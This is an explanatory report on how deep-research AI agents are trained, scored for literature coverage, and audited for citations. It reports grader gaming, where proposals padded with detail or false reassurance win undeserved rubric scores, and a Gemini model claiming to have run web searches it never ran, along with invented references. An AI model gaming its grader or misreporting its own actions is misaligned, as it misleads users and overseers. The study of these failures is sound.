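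Scoring answers as right or wrong can also encourage guessing, because a wrong answer scores no lower than admitting ignorance. One result in the system card fits this. On a test for stereotyping, the correct answer to the ambiguous questions is that one can't tell. The deep-research model got 63% of these questions right, compared with 97% for GPT-4o. However, o1-preview, an earlier reasoning model, also scored 63%, so the browsing tasks may not be the cause.

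### DR Tulu 2 and the simulated web

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, publishes much of what OpenAI keeps private. *DR Tulu* (2025) describes its first deep-research agent, which was trained with live tools for searching Google, opening web pages and finding passages in papers. Live search was a bottleneck. According to Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026, a training run can make about 10 million searches, and the fees for the first agent were around $5,000 per run. Search companies also limit the rate of requests. At 300 requests a second, the limit Ai2 assumes in its comparison, 10 million searches take more than nine hours, however many processors the developers add.

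Live tools also sometimes fail. *VideoResearchAgent* (2026) trains agents to research questions by watching online videos. In that work, a live video search took 12.93 seconds on average and succeeded 73.3% of the time, while a local simulator answered in under 0.4 seconds and always succeeded.

Chen, Faria and colleagues, in *DR Tulu 2*, replace live search with a method called DR-Anything, which builds the questions, the checks and a private search engine together. It starts from a collection of documents and at least 100 seeds, such as names, facts or documents that users have clicked on. The process runs roughly as follows, with an invented example from the school question:

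1. A deep-research agent takes one seed, say the name of a district, and explores the collection. It finds the board's minutes, an evaluation and a budget.
2. From these notes, the agent writes a question that needs all three documents, together with a verifier, which is the answer or the list of criteria for checking a response. The model in training sees the question but never the notes.
3. The system predicts which queries an agent would try on that question, such as "later school start bus costs". It runs them on the real web once and saves the pages.
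4. The saved pages join the collection, and a local search engine indexes everything.

Many of the saved pages are about other districts or other subjects. Goodtech's *DR Tulu 2*, a report in the French trade press, calls them distractors and explains that they make the local collection more like the real web. Without them, almost any query would lead straight to the answer. The local engine ranks pages with BM25, a standard formula that counts the words a page shares with the query, giving rare words more weight.

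Chen and colleagues built three such environments, for general web search, company financial filings and scientific literature. In these environments, they trained Qwen3.5-4B, a small model with 4 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning alone. They skipped the step, used by many developers, of first having a small model imitate the output of a larger one. Each attempt could use up to 150 tool calls and a context window of 128,000 tokens. According to Ai2, earlier open agents had context windows of 16,000 to 64,000 tokens, and some were limited to as few as 10 tool calls.

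Skills learned in simulation might not carry over to the real web, and earlier studies had found such a gap. To test this, Chen and colleagues had the untrained model, the model trained on live search and the model trained in simulation answer questions on the live web.

| | Untrained | Trained on live search | Trained in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the live web | 27.5% | 35.4% | 38.2% |
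| Search fees for training | – | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Average wait for searches, per attempt | – | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |

The simulation cut the time spent waiting for search results 233-fold. Training as a whole speeds up much less, because the model still has to write its queries and reasoning. The 2.8-point lead over live training is small, and Chen and colleagues claim only that there is no gap.

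They also found that the design of the copy affects the results. With the same questions, a collection enlarged with the predicted web pages worked better than a fixed one such as Wikipedia. Agents trained with a weaker search engine searched more persistently and were later more accurate on the live web than agents trained with a stronger one that matches pages by meaning. That fits the problem Nong and colleagues worked on, since an agent that often gets poor results has more practice at rewording its queries.

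The finished model, DR-Tulu2-4B, averaged 49.3 over ten benchmarks, against 39.6 for the best earlier open deep-research agent. It came within 0.9 points of Qwen3.5-397B, a general model almost a hundred times its size. On BrowseComp it scored 44.6%, about half the score of the model behind Google's April agents. This is good evidence that training in simulation works for a small model. It is unclear whether a company would gain as much by applying it to a much larger, already skilled model.

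### Scoring work that has no single right answer

Developers score long reports and research proposals by writing a rubric and asking a model judge whether the text meets each criterion. They cannot grade a ten-page report on school hours against a hidden answer, because two good reports might have hardly a sentence in common. A research proposal is even harder to score because the result of the research is unknown.

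The table shows scores for the earlier proposal to test later school hours in 40 schools, using an invented rubric with five criteria. The second column shows the scores for the proposal as it stands, and the third shows the scores after one sentence is added: "Forty schools are enough, because a 2019 pilot in similar schools found large gains."

| Criterion | Original | With the extra sentence |
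|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random which schools start later | Yes | Yes |
| Justifies the number of schools | No | Yes |
| Gives all pupils the same test | Yes | Yes |
| Measures sleep as well as grades | Yes | Yes |
| Names a result that would count against the hypothesis | Yes | Yes |
| Score | 4/5 = 0.8 | 5/5 = 1.0 |

Now suppose that the 2019 pilot never took place and that the study would actually need 120 schools. The second version is then worse because it gives false reassurance, but reinforcement learning would still push the model towards it, since a judge that reads only the text can't detect the errors. The rubric also has no criterion for whether the schools that start later shorten their day. If they do, their pupils get less teaching, and the study can't separate the effect of sleep from the effect of lost lessons. A proposal that ignores this problem can still score 1.0.

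The team behind the first DR Tulu tried to make rubrics harder to satisfy in this way. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, the conference version of its paper, explains that most open agents were trained only on short questions with checkable answers, which prepares them poorly for writing long reports. The team's method updates the rubrics as the model improves, using new information from searches and differences between the model's own responses. This helps with checking facts and with telling good responses from slightly better ones. An updated rubric might catch the invented pilot if the searches covered it.

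### Training a model to write research proposals

In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), most of them at Meta, applied rubrics to research proposals, which they call "research plans". Carrying out thousands of proposed studies to see which ones work would be slow, expensive and, in medicine, unethical, so the team relied on published papers, whose researchers had already worked out what a good study of their question needed.

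A language model, Llama-4-Maverick, read each paper and picked out up to three ideas that were new to it. For each idea, it wrote a research goal describing the situation before the researchers solved the problem, a list of 15 criteria for a good proposal, and a model solution. A second model, Claude Sonnet 4, cut each list to 10 criteria and kept the best set. This produced 6,872 training goals from machine-learning papers. Goel and colleagues built similar sets from medical papers and from preprints in eight fields.

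One of the goals is to find a way to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. About half of its ten criteria repeat requirements from the goal, for example that the method must be fully automatic. The rest cover things the goal doesn't mention. One of these requires a trial-and-error approach, which looks like the paper's own solution, so a proposal that solved the problem in a different and perhaps better way would lose a tenth of its score.

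During training, Qwen3-30B wrote eight proposals for each goal, and an unchanged copy of the original model graded them. The grader could see the criteria and a reference solution, which makes grading easier than writing. For each criterion, it checked the relevant part of the proposal for seven general faults, such as vagueness, overlooked flaws or wasted effort, and counted the criterion as met only if it found none. The reward was the fraction of criteria met, minus 1 if the proposal ran over 750 words or broke the required format. Longer text is more likely to touch on each criterion, and proposals in early versions kept getting longer, so Goel and colleagues added the word limit.

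Training with rubrics also worked better than training on reference solutions. In a test with a smaller model, training it to copy the reference solutions lowered the share of criteria it met from 12.0% to 3.4%, as graded by Claude. The model picked up the style of the solutions, even their first word, but ignored explicit requirements. Reinforcement learning with rubrics raised the share to 29.7%. The reference solutions met only 24.1%, but they were Llama's summaries of published research, which were vague and left out important details, so the trained model's higher score does not mean it surpassed the research itself.

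Twenty-five machine-learning experts compared proposals from the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-30B on 100 goals. Three experts judged each pair, and each had 45 minutes per comparison, for a total of 225 hours.

| Question put to the experts | Share preferring the trained model |
|---|---|
| Overall usefulness to a graduate student | 70.0% |
| Meets the requirements of the goal | 77.1% |
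| Likely to lead to better results | 73.4% |
| Soundness of the investigation | 72.5% |
| Clarity about what to do | 43.7% |
| Feasibility, without needless steps | 36.4% |

The overall preference is clear, although the average score rose only from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts judged only the written proposals, and nobody carried out the studies. They rated the trained model's proposals as less feasible, which may be more useful to know for anyone who has to do the research.

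The grading explains part of that weakness. As training went on, the grader's scores for cost and effort kept rising, while Claude, a stronger model not used in the training, marked the proposals down on the same point. After about 120 steps, the two graders' overall scores also began to diverge. The later proposals contained more superfluous detail, which may have earned undeserved marks from the weaker grader, much as the invented pilot did. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version from step 100. They had a stronger model to check the grader against, but a company training the best model in the world has none and would need human experts.

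The trained versions also improved on medical papers and preprints, where three leading models scored them 12 to 22% higher than the original model. Those models' scores agreed only weakly with the human experts' judgments on individual proposals, so the averages are more trustworthy than any single score. The version trained on medical papers did 15% better than the original on machine-learning goals, which suggests that it had learned something general about what a proposal should contain. GPT-5-Thinking, a far more capable model without this training, still scored much higher than any of them.

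The trained model had no search tool, so it could not check whether the study it proposed had already been done. Its goals came from published papers, and Goel and colleagues deliberately left judgements of novelty and value to human researchers. As a next step, they suggest applying rubric training to systems that search and run code. Ai2's science environment is a partial step in that direction. Its agent can search and its tasks come from scientific documents, but the agent only has to synthesize existing literature.

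## What literature does the agent find, and what does it miss?

A deep-research agent can only use what its tools can find and open. Commercial agents mostly search the open web, where search engines rank the papers and publishers decide how much of each one a visitor can read. Several teams have compared agents with expert-written reviews, and in most of these comparisons the agents missed about half or more of the papers the experts included.

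### How papers reach the agent

Suppose a journal has published an evaluation of later school hours. The paper can reach the agent in several ways:

- The search tool lists the article's page, with its title and perhaps a short extract.
- The agent opens that page. If the journal charges readers, the page shows only the abstract, a short summary that seldom explains how the researchers measured grades.
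- The agent finds a free copy and reads the full text. Free copies exist when the journal is open access, meaning free to all readers, or when a researcher has posted the manuscript elsewhere.
- The user uploads the PDF.
- The user or their employer connects a database that holds the paper.

Haas and Tadepalli write that Google's April agents accept PDFs, data tables, images, audio and video as uploads. The database partners they name, FactSet, S&P Global and PitchBook, sell financial data rather than journal articles. An agent can't make up for searching in the wrong place. Anthropic says, for example, that an agent searching the web for information that exists only in a company's Slack messages is "doomed from the start".

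Wheeler (2025), in *Deep research and open access*, sorted the 77 citations in a Gemini report on measuring stress in police officers. Thirty-nine were peer-reviewed papers that anyone could read in full, and ten were papers for which the agent apparently had only the abstract. Another 23 were free reports from governments and think tanks, and five were blogs or company papers. Hardly any of the citations came from the major criminology journals, though Wheeler, a criminologist, didn't know this topic well enough to say whether those journals had covered it. In a ChatGPT report on gunshot detection, three of the 32 web links led to the personal website of one researcher who posts his own papers there, and two led to the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency.

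### How much of the experts' literature the agents find

Recall and precision measure the overlap between an agent's list of papers and an expert's. Recall is the share of the expert's papers that the agent found. Precision is the share of the agent's papers that are on the expert's list. If an expert cites 50 papers and an agent lists 40, of which 10 are on the expert's list, recall is 20% and precision is 25%.

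Systematic reviews provide the most demanding lists to check an agent's results against. Reviewers search databases with fixed keywords and include every study that meets rules they set in advance, so a missing study is clearly a mistake. *Comparing Manual and ChatGPT Deep Research on Systematic Search and Selection* (Bencze, Sokolowski and colleagues, 2025) reports a May 2025 test in which ChatGPT deep research searched PubMed, a free index of medical papers, for work on artificial intelligence in dental implants. Two reviewers searched by hand with the same keywords and rules and found 23 eligible papers. ChatGPT listed 13, of which 11 were on the reviewers' list and two did not exist. The agent took 19 minutes, and the reviewers took 13 and 15 hours.

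In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature*, Romanov, Bax and Niederer (2026) asked seven agents to find the original measurements behind a 2006 review of how strongly calcium binds to a heart-muscle protein. The review drew on 19 papers, many from the 1980s. The agents could list up to 20 papers, and each ran five times. Claude's Research did best, with an average recall of 53.7%.

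*Do AI chatbots find what experts would?* (Liu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested ordinary chat with web search, not deep-research modes, using 20 reviews from Cochrane, an organisation known for rigorous reviews of medical treatments. The researchers collected 720 answers in July 2026. Cochrane published the reviews after the models' training data ended, and the researchers told the chatbots to use original studies rather than existing reviews.

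Other teams compared the papers that agents found with those that experts had cited in published surveys. *ReportBench* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) had agents write reports on the subjects of 100 surveys and compared the references. *TaxoBench* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) used 72 surveys about language models, but asked the agents directly for an organised list of papers.

| Test | Expert list | System | Recall | Precision |
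|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bencze and colleagues, May 2025 | 23 papers | ChatGPT deep research | 47.8% | 85% (11 of 13) |
| Li and colleagues, July 2025 | 153 papers on average | ChatGPT deep research (o3) | 3.3% | 38.5% |
| | | Gemini Deep Research (2.5 Pro) | 3.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues, late 2025 | 53 papers on average | ChatGPT deep research (o3) | 20.9% | 29.3% |
| | | Gemini Deep Research | 15.2% | 18.9% |
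| Zhang and colleagues, later re-test | The same | GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 23.8% | 13.7% |
| Romanov and colleagues, 2026 | 19 papers | Claude Research | 53.7% | – |
| | | ChatGPT deep research | 38.9% | – |
| Liu, Jin and colleagues, July 2026 | 442 studies in 20 reviews | ChatGPT (GPT-5.5), ordinary chat | 63.1% | 64.6% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5, ordinary chat | 37.0% | 52.3% |
| | | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary chat | 17.3% | 69.0% |

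The 3% recall figures make the agents look worse than they are. ChatGPT's reports in that test cited about ten sources each, so with 153 references to find, their recall could not have exceeded 6 or 7%. A short source list explains less of Gemini's low recall, because Gemini cited 32 sources and found almost no more of the experts' papers. The experts' lists are also an imperfect standard, since survey writers cite many papers for background and another expert would have chosen some different ones.

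Zhang and colleagues' re-test is the best evidence on progress because it uses the same 72 surveys. GPT-5.6 Sol listed 94 papers per survey, against 35 for the o3 agent, but recall rose by only three points and precision fell by more than half. Qwen3.8-Max listed 171 papers and reached 25.1% recall with 8% precision. Unlike the earlier agents, the newer models ran outside their makers' research products and received a neutral description of each topic instead of the survey's title. Gemini's earlier score may also be too low, because its prompt mistakenly described the field as "LLM alignment" for all 72 surveys.

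The models' searches have clearly improved when measured against systematic reviews. *Generative artificial intelligence use in evidence synthesis* summarised three older studies in which the searches found between 4% and 32% of the relevant papers. Newer results are mostly higher, but they vary too much between topics to show a trend or rank the models. Claude did best in the heart-muscle test and ChatGPT in the Cochrane test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did badly in both.

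Results also vary between runs. In the heart-muscle test, Claude's recall ranged from 37% to 74% and Gemini's from 5% to 37%. *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* (2025), an earlier guide by two of the same researchers, ran one prompt three times in each product and compared the papers cited in each pair of reports. The overlap was the number of papers that both reports cited divided by the number that at least one cited. Two reports with 20 papers each and 10 in common would score 10/30, or 33%. The average overlap was 31% for ChatGPT, 23% for Claude and 9% for Gemini, so a single report cites only some of the papers that repeated runs would find.

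Repeating the search recovers some of the missing papers but not all. In the Cochrane test, 114 of the 442 studies appeared in none of the 720 answers. Average recall was modestly higher when the prompt presented the user as a researcher (42.8%) than as a patient asking the same question (36.1%).

### What search ranking does

Search engines rank pages partly by how well their words match the query and partly by signs of popularity. Neither measures scientific quality. According to *Sage* (2026), a benchmark for the search tools that agents use, most commercial deep-research agents rely on proprietary search services that match surface wording. A search for "school start times grades" could therefore miss a paper called "Bell schedules and academic achievement" unless the agent also searches with those words.

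Content farms also exploit the ranking by publishing large numbers of cheaply produced articles written to appear high in search results. Anthropic's human testers noticed that early versions of its Research agents consistently chose such pages over academic PDFs and personal blogs that were more authoritative but ranked lower. Anthropic's engineers added guidelines on source quality to the agents' prompts, which they say helped to resolve the problem. They published no before-and-after figures, so it's hard to know how much of the bias remains. Pages can also contain text written to mislead the agent.

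Agents don't always follow instructions about sources. The prompt in *The Prompt Engineering Report Distilled* asked for original research only. ChatGPT and Claude complied, but in each run Gemini cited three to eight review articles and five to ten blogs, tutorials and similar pages.

Ranking may also favour papers that are already prominent. Liu, Jin and colleagues found that the typical medical trial their chatbots retrieved at least once had 195 participants, compared with 97 for trials the chatbots never retrieved. After allowing for publication year, citations and free access, each doubling of a trial's size raised the odds of finding it by 50%. Missing small trials does limited harm to an estimate of an average effect, which depends mostly on large trials, but it does more harm to research on rare conditions or new treatments, for which there may be only small trials.

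*How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports a similar tilt toward highly cited papers in ten language models. The median confirmed reference had between 359 and 1,132 citations, depending on the model, compared with a typical 50 to 100 in the same fields. The references came from the models themselves rather than from deep-research products, so training could explain the pattern better than search ranking does.

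### What paywalls do

An agent limited to free papers would cover some fields much better than others. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026), which describes a research system with this limit, reports that more than 80% of papers are free in astronomy and tropical medicine, 50 to 55% in biomedicine, and less than 10% in pharmacy and chemical engineering. According to the paper, such a system may miss about half of the relevant literature. These percentages come largely from studies published in 2018, so they may be higher now.

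The evidence that paywalls have this effect is mixed. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, between 77% and 92% of each model's confirmed citations were free to read, compared with the 50 to 55% that the paper gives for published research as a whole. In *Peer-reviewed by human experts*, specialists found that an AI-written review of cross-education, in which training one limb strengthens the other, used mostly free articles and almost entirely neglected subscription journals. However, 37% of the real papers that the agents cited in the heart-muscle test were behind a paywall. In the Cochrane test, free access made no significant difference to whether a chatbot found a trial, after accounting for other features.

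These results fit together if a paywall blocks access to a paper's full text but doesn't stop an agent from finding the paper. PubMed shows the abstracts of subscription articles, so a chatbot can find and cite a trial when it can read only the abstract, as with the ten abstracts in Wheeler's count. Paywalls could make papers harder to find outside medicine, where there may be no free index as complete as PubMed.

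Uploading the papers avoids both problems. Romanov and colleagues also gave models 18 of the 19 heart-muscle papers as files (they could not obtain the last one), with a prompt written by an expert, and asked them to extract the measurements and the conditions of each experiment. GPT-5.5 got 95.7% of the details right. With a prompt it wrote itself, it still got 90.3% right on eight of the papers. When ChatGPT's deep-research mode had to find the papers as well, the figure fell to 37.1%, even after pooling five runs. Much of that drop must come from papers the agent never found, but the test doesn't show how much of the rest came from paywalls and how much from misreading.

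The main danger in planning a new study is proposing something that already exists. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that agents can't check a result against earlier work they can't access. It argues that work presented as public knowledge should be readable by everyone, including machines.

### Omission

Checking a report's citations one by one tests precision and will catch invented papers and many wrong claims. It gives no information about recall because, as Willison observed in February 2025, it won't catch what the searches missed. Suppose a report on school hours cites ten real studies and describes them correctly, and nine of them found better grades. If the agent missed a large trial that found no effect, every link will check out even though the full evidence doesn't support the report's conclusion.

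In the dental test, ChatGPT's report cited a review on using artificial intelligence to recognise implants in X-rays, gave accuracies above 90% and concluded that the technology was a powerful diagnostic aid. The human reviewers had seven more papers on that subject, but nothing in the report indicated that any were missing. The report also stated that no studies had applied artificial intelligence directly to implant surfaces, and the manual search found none either. Both passages are worded with equal confidence, so a reader without the manual search couldn't have told which one to trust.

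Users can get some idea of a report's recall by checking it for papers they already know. If it omits three of the five most important studies, it has probably missed many others. Giving the agent the known papers in advance partly helps. *Exploring the Dilemma of AI Use in Medical Research and Knowledge Synthesis* describes a test in early 2025 in which four tools wrote a review of what the eye reveals about general health. The tools varied in whether they included the landmark papers, so the researchers gave them a shortlist to include and encouraged them to look further. This works for experts, but newcomers, who need the help more, have no list to start from.

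### What BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA measure

Developers usually report how well their agents search with BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA, which test different skills from those needed for a literature review.

A BrowseComp question has one answer, like the name of the school district in the earlier training example, while a DeepSearchQA question asks for a complete set of answers. An invented example is "Which US states have passed a law on school start times since 2015, and which of them later changed it?" An agent loses marks for leaving out a state and for including a wrong one. Haas and Basu Mallick describe the 900 tasks, which cover 17 fields, as chains in which each step depends on the one before.

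Scores on both have risen quickly, as the earlier figures for Google's December and April agents showed. In December 2025, GPT-5 Pro had the highest BrowseComp score in Google's comparison, at 59.5%, according to the chart reproduced in The Decoder's *Google opens updated Deep Research Agent to developers with new API*. By spring 2026, the best published results were between 85% and 90%.

### How DRBench Pro measures coverage

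Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *DRBench Pro*, test whether a report covers its subject. They published the benchmark in October 2026 and built it from Wikipedia in four steps:

1. They chose 48 subjects, two in each of 24 domains. Examples are the Hugo Award and the Treaty of Waitangi.
2. For each subject, they followed links from its Wikipedia article up to three steps away. They kept 50 linked articles at the first step and up to five from each article after that. This gives a tree with about 1,500 links.
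3. A model, Claude Opus 4.8, picked three sets of ten branches from each tree, where a branch is one first-step article and everything that follows from it. Each set became one test case, making 144 in all.
4. For each case, the model wrote a research question and turned every link into a rubric item, which asks whether a report covers the relationship between the two linked articles. There are 44,102 items, or about 306 per case.

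The agent receives only the question. A model judge then decides whether its report covers each item, and a formula turns the decisions into two scores. Breadth measures how many of the ten branches the report touches, and depth measures how far it follows them. Consider a tiny branch with just two links, the second leading on from the first:

| What the report covers | Breadth of the branch | Depth of the branch |
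|---|---|---|
| Neither link | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first link | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Only the second link | 0.40 | 0.56 |
| Both links | 1 | 1 |

The breadth of the whole report is the plain average of its ten branches. For depth, the formula sorts the branches from best to worst and gives each one half the weight of the one before, so a report can earn a good score from a few well-developed branches. The overall score is the geometric mean of the two, which is the square root of their product:

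overall coverage = √(breadth × depth)

A report that covers one branch completely and ignores the other nine has a breadth of 0.10 and a depth of 0.50, so its overall coverage is √(0.10 × 0.50) = 0.22. This geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average of 0.30 because it penalises a report that is weak in either breadth or depth. A report that covers only the first link of every branch has a breadth of 0.60 and a depth of 0.25, and scores √(0.60 × 0.25) = 0.39. Huang and colleagues calculate this score for each of the 144 cases and then average the results.

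They tested 16 systems. These are the scores of the best six that searched the live web:

| System | Type | Overall | Breadth | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Model with web search | 57.04% | 53.09% | 61.91% |
| Grok 4.5 | Model with web search | 50.98% | 49.06% | 53.69% |
| o3 Deep Research | Deep-research agent | 49.45% | 45.77% | 54.32% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Model with web search | 47.80% | 43.13% | 53.96% |
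| Perplexity Sonar Deep Research | Deep-research agent | 46.06% | 40.00% | 54.08% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Model with web search | 45.50% | 42.65% | 49.44% |

Neither Claude's Research nor Google's own deep-research agents were tested. Depth scores are higher than breadth scores throughout, partly because the formula favours each report's best branches.

The scores match human judgement fairly well. Three experts rated 72 of the reports, and their ranking of overall quality correlated at 0.83 with the benchmark's. A perfect score would require a report to mention about 300 specific relationships, which few human writers would attempt, so the best system's 57% doesn't mean that it missed 43% of what matters.

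The test also uses Wikipedia rather than research papers as its reference material, which may favour systems that read Wikipedia. Qwen3.8 Max scored 47.94% when it could search only a stored copy of Wikipedia and 36.53% with its own web search, though the two set-ups differed in other ways. A Claude model built the test and a Claude model came first, which is another possible source of bias. Huang and colleagues checked this by rebuilding ten cases with Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model. Claude Opus 5 still led, but its margin over Grok 4.5 shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6.

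### Why a good searcher can still cover a field poorly

Gemini 3.1 Pro's results vary widely between tests. SiliconANGLE reported that it scored 85.9 on BrowseComp, but it reached 45.5% coverage on DRBench Pro, and the deep-research mode of Google's app found between 5% and 37% of the experts' papers in the heart-muscle test. Part of the gap may come from the app rather than the model. In another part of the heart-muscle study, Gemini 3.1 Pro repeatedly failed to run the web searches it had been asked for, and typically wrote that it had run them.

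The rest of the gap comes from the questions. A BrowseComp question describes its target, so the agent can test each candidate against the description and stop when one fits. It needs to find only one page that gives the answer. A DeepSearchQA question is harder because the agent must find every member of a set, but the question still specifies what belongs in it. If the question asks for states with a law on school hours, for example, the agent can go through all fifty.

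The question "What do we know about later school hours?" contains no such description, so the agent has to work out which topics belong to the subject. It could name the obscure district and list every state with a law, yet leave parents' working days out of its review.

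## How is the report written, and do its citations hold?

After searching, a deep-research agent has to condense what it has read into a few pages and attach sources to the claims. Audits published in 2026 found that most of the links lead to real pages on the right subject, but that those pages much less often support the sentences that cite them.

### From notes to text

The work has four parts, and systems differ in which agent does each part and in what order.

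1. Compression. An agent reduces each page to a note. A 40-page evaluation of a district's later start might become "Attendance up 2 points, school day 40 minutes shorter, no data on grades".
2. Outlining. An agent settles the headings and decides which notes belong under each.
3. Drafting. A model writes the text, usually from the notes rather than the original pages.
4. Citation. An agent links sentences to sources.

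The system in *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) writes an outline before it searches. The outline lists subtopics and facts to look up, so it also serves as a search plan.

*Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026), a study that traces mistakes in reports back to the agent responsible, lists the material that the writing model in such a system can draw on, which includes the search plan, a short note from each subagent, and a numbered list of the web addresses that the subagents verified. The plan usually has no citations, so a sentence based on it may have no source. The list of addresses includes titles, and the model may treat a title as a finding, for example by turning an article called "Do later bells mean better grades?" into a claim that they do. References are also numbered separately in each note, so source 3 in one note may be a different page from source 3 in another. The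 model has to renumber them when it merges the notes, and one slip can attach a correct sentence to the wrong page.

In Anthropic's system, the separate citation agent works last, going through the documents and the report to find where citations belong. The engineers write that this ensures every claim is properly attributed, but they give no measurements. The citation agent has the advantage that it can compare a sentence with the documents themselves and not only with a subagent's summary of them. The weakness is that it works on sentences that are already written. If no document supports a sentence, the agent could leave it uncited, attach the nearest match or ask for a rewrite, and Anthropic doesn't say which it does.

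### Citing afterwards, or starting from claims

*Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) compares its method with two older ones. In the first, the model writes its answer, and software then looks for the document sentences that best match each part of it, either by shared words, using the BM25 formula, or by similar meaning. But a sentence can match a claim closely and still contradict it, as "Later hours raised attendance but not grades" contradicts "Later hours raised attendance and grades". The second method, ReClaim, alternates between writing a claim and producing the evidence for it, with software that restricts what the model may write next. It needs a separately trained model for each step.

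*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of the two approaches by Saxena and colleagues, who found a consistent trade-off between coverage and correctness.

A third option is to start from a list of sourced claims. For the school question, the list might read:

- Attendance rose 2 points in the first year (district evaluation).
- The school day became 40 minutes shorter (district evaluation).
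- Extra buses cost $2 million a year (state budget report).

The model then writes using only these entries, so a sentence that matches none of them is easy to spot as unsupported. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026), a position paper, argues that every key claim should be linked to specific evidence in this way, and that the links should make contradictions between sources visible.

*Paper Pilot* (2026), which describes a system for drafting scientific manuscripts, tested whether limiting the writing model to supplied sources would make it flag missing evidence. The sources left some subtopics uncovered, but the model was told to include at least one citation for every subtopic. With the rule limiting it to those sources, the model marked 88 of the 90 gaps with a visible placeholder describing the missing evidence. Without the rule, it marked none. GPT-4o mini, one of the two models tested,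 filled all 60 of its gaps with confident prose that had no citations, so checking only the citations would have found nothing wrong.

Checking the text after writing also helps. *Wyvern* (2026) describes a report-writing system that revises claims against the sources. This step raised citation recall, the share of claims that the citations support, from 60.9% to 73.8%. Among claims that had a citation, the share rose from 84.3% to 94.6%. Most of the claims that remained unsupported had no citation.

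### Four kinds of failure

Suppose the agent has retrieved only the two documents listed above, the district evaluation and the state budget report. These invented sentences show four ways its report could fail.

| Failure | Sentence in the report | What is wrong | What would catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | "Grades rose by 6% in the first year." | Neither document mentions a rise in grades | Looking for the figure in the sources |
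| Misattribution | "Extra buses cost $2 million a year, according to the district evaluation." | The figure comes from the budget report | Opening the cited source |
| Missing necessary fact | "Attendance rose by 2 points after the change." | True, but the school day also became 40 minutes shorter, which may explain the rise | Reading the whole evaluation |
| Reference that doesn't exist | "A 2021 trial in the *Journal of School Timetabling* confirmed the gain." | There is no such trial or journal | Searching for the title |

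Real errors often belong in more than one row. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (2026), a test of professional investment reports, describes a report that dated the end of a British competition investigation into Amazon to February 2024, though the government page it cited gives 3 November. The citation is a misattribution, and the date is also a hallucination unless the agent saw it somewhere else. Another report stated correctly that Synopsys was buying Ansys for $35 billion but cited an invented link, which led nowhere and had no record in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages.

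A missing fact, like a missing paper, is hard to notice because every sentence in the report can still be true. In a literature review, the omission may mislead the reader about one study. Someone planning a new study could design it around a gain in attendance without knowing that the gain came from a shorter day.

### Checking a report claim by claim

A claim-by-claim check has three steps. A model splits the report into small statements, software fetches the pages that each one cites, and a model judge decides whether the pages support it. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) uses three verdicts, which are supported, contradicted and insufficient, and calculates two scores from them:

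citation faithfulness = supported claims ÷ claims with at least one link

claim groundedness = supported claims ÷ all claims

If a report makes 50 claims, links 40 of them to sources, and those sources support 30, its faithfulness is 30/40 = 75% and its groundedness is 30/50 = 60%. An agent can raise its faithfulness by linking only its safest claims, while groundedness counts every claim without a link as a failure, which can be harsh. *Thomson* (2026), a technical report that includes a deep-research evaluation, notes that models often cite a source only the first time they make a claim, so a repeated claim may look unsupported when its source is two paragraphs earlier.

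*DeepTRACE* (Venkit, Zhou and colleagues) builds two grids for each report, one showing which sources each statement cites and the other showing which sources support it. In the school example, the sentence about buses would be marked under the evaluation in the first grid and under the budget report in the second. Such a mismatch is a misattribution, and a statement with no marks in the second grid has no support.

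*CompareDR* (2026) prompts its judge to give separate verdicts on whether the cited page supports a claim and whether the claim is true. The judge may use only the originally cited material for the first verdict, but any evidence it has for the second. The Synopsys sentence would fail the first and pass the second. The judge must not use what it remembers from training or treat a page it couldn't open as a contradiction.

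Some checks are stricter than others, so their error rates are hard to compare. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) checks the agent's statements throughout the run, including its reasoning between searches. It accepts reasonable next-step inferences and common knowledge even if no single source states them. Other checks count anything absent from the cited page as an error.

Human checkers are not a reliable standard either. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues gave PhD-level specialists claims from their fields to check, and hid among them some whose correct verdict was already known. Without help, the specialists judged only 60.8% of those hidden claims correctly. A user who skims a few sources would probably do worse.

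### Audits of the commercial products

Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the largest check of links in the products themselves, published in April as *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*. They tested every link in reports that ten systems had already written for the 100 tasks of DeepResearch Bench. They counted a link as dead if it returned an error or failed to connect, and as invented if it was dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine. They left out pages that block automated visitors, since nearly all of those turned out to exist.

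| System | Links checked | Links per report | Dead | Invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 41 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 11,309 | 113 | 18.5% | 13.3% |
| Eight models with ordinary web search | 7,839 | 3 to 24 | 6.8% | 4.8% |

The dead links include the invented ones, which number about 15 in an average Gemini report and one or two in an OpenAI report. About two-thirds of OpenAI's dead links had once led to real pages, which suggests that its agent retrieved pages but used a partly outdated index. Rao and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's agent may cite only addresses it has visited, and that Gemini's may combine patterns from several real addresses into a new one, but they can't see inside either product to check.

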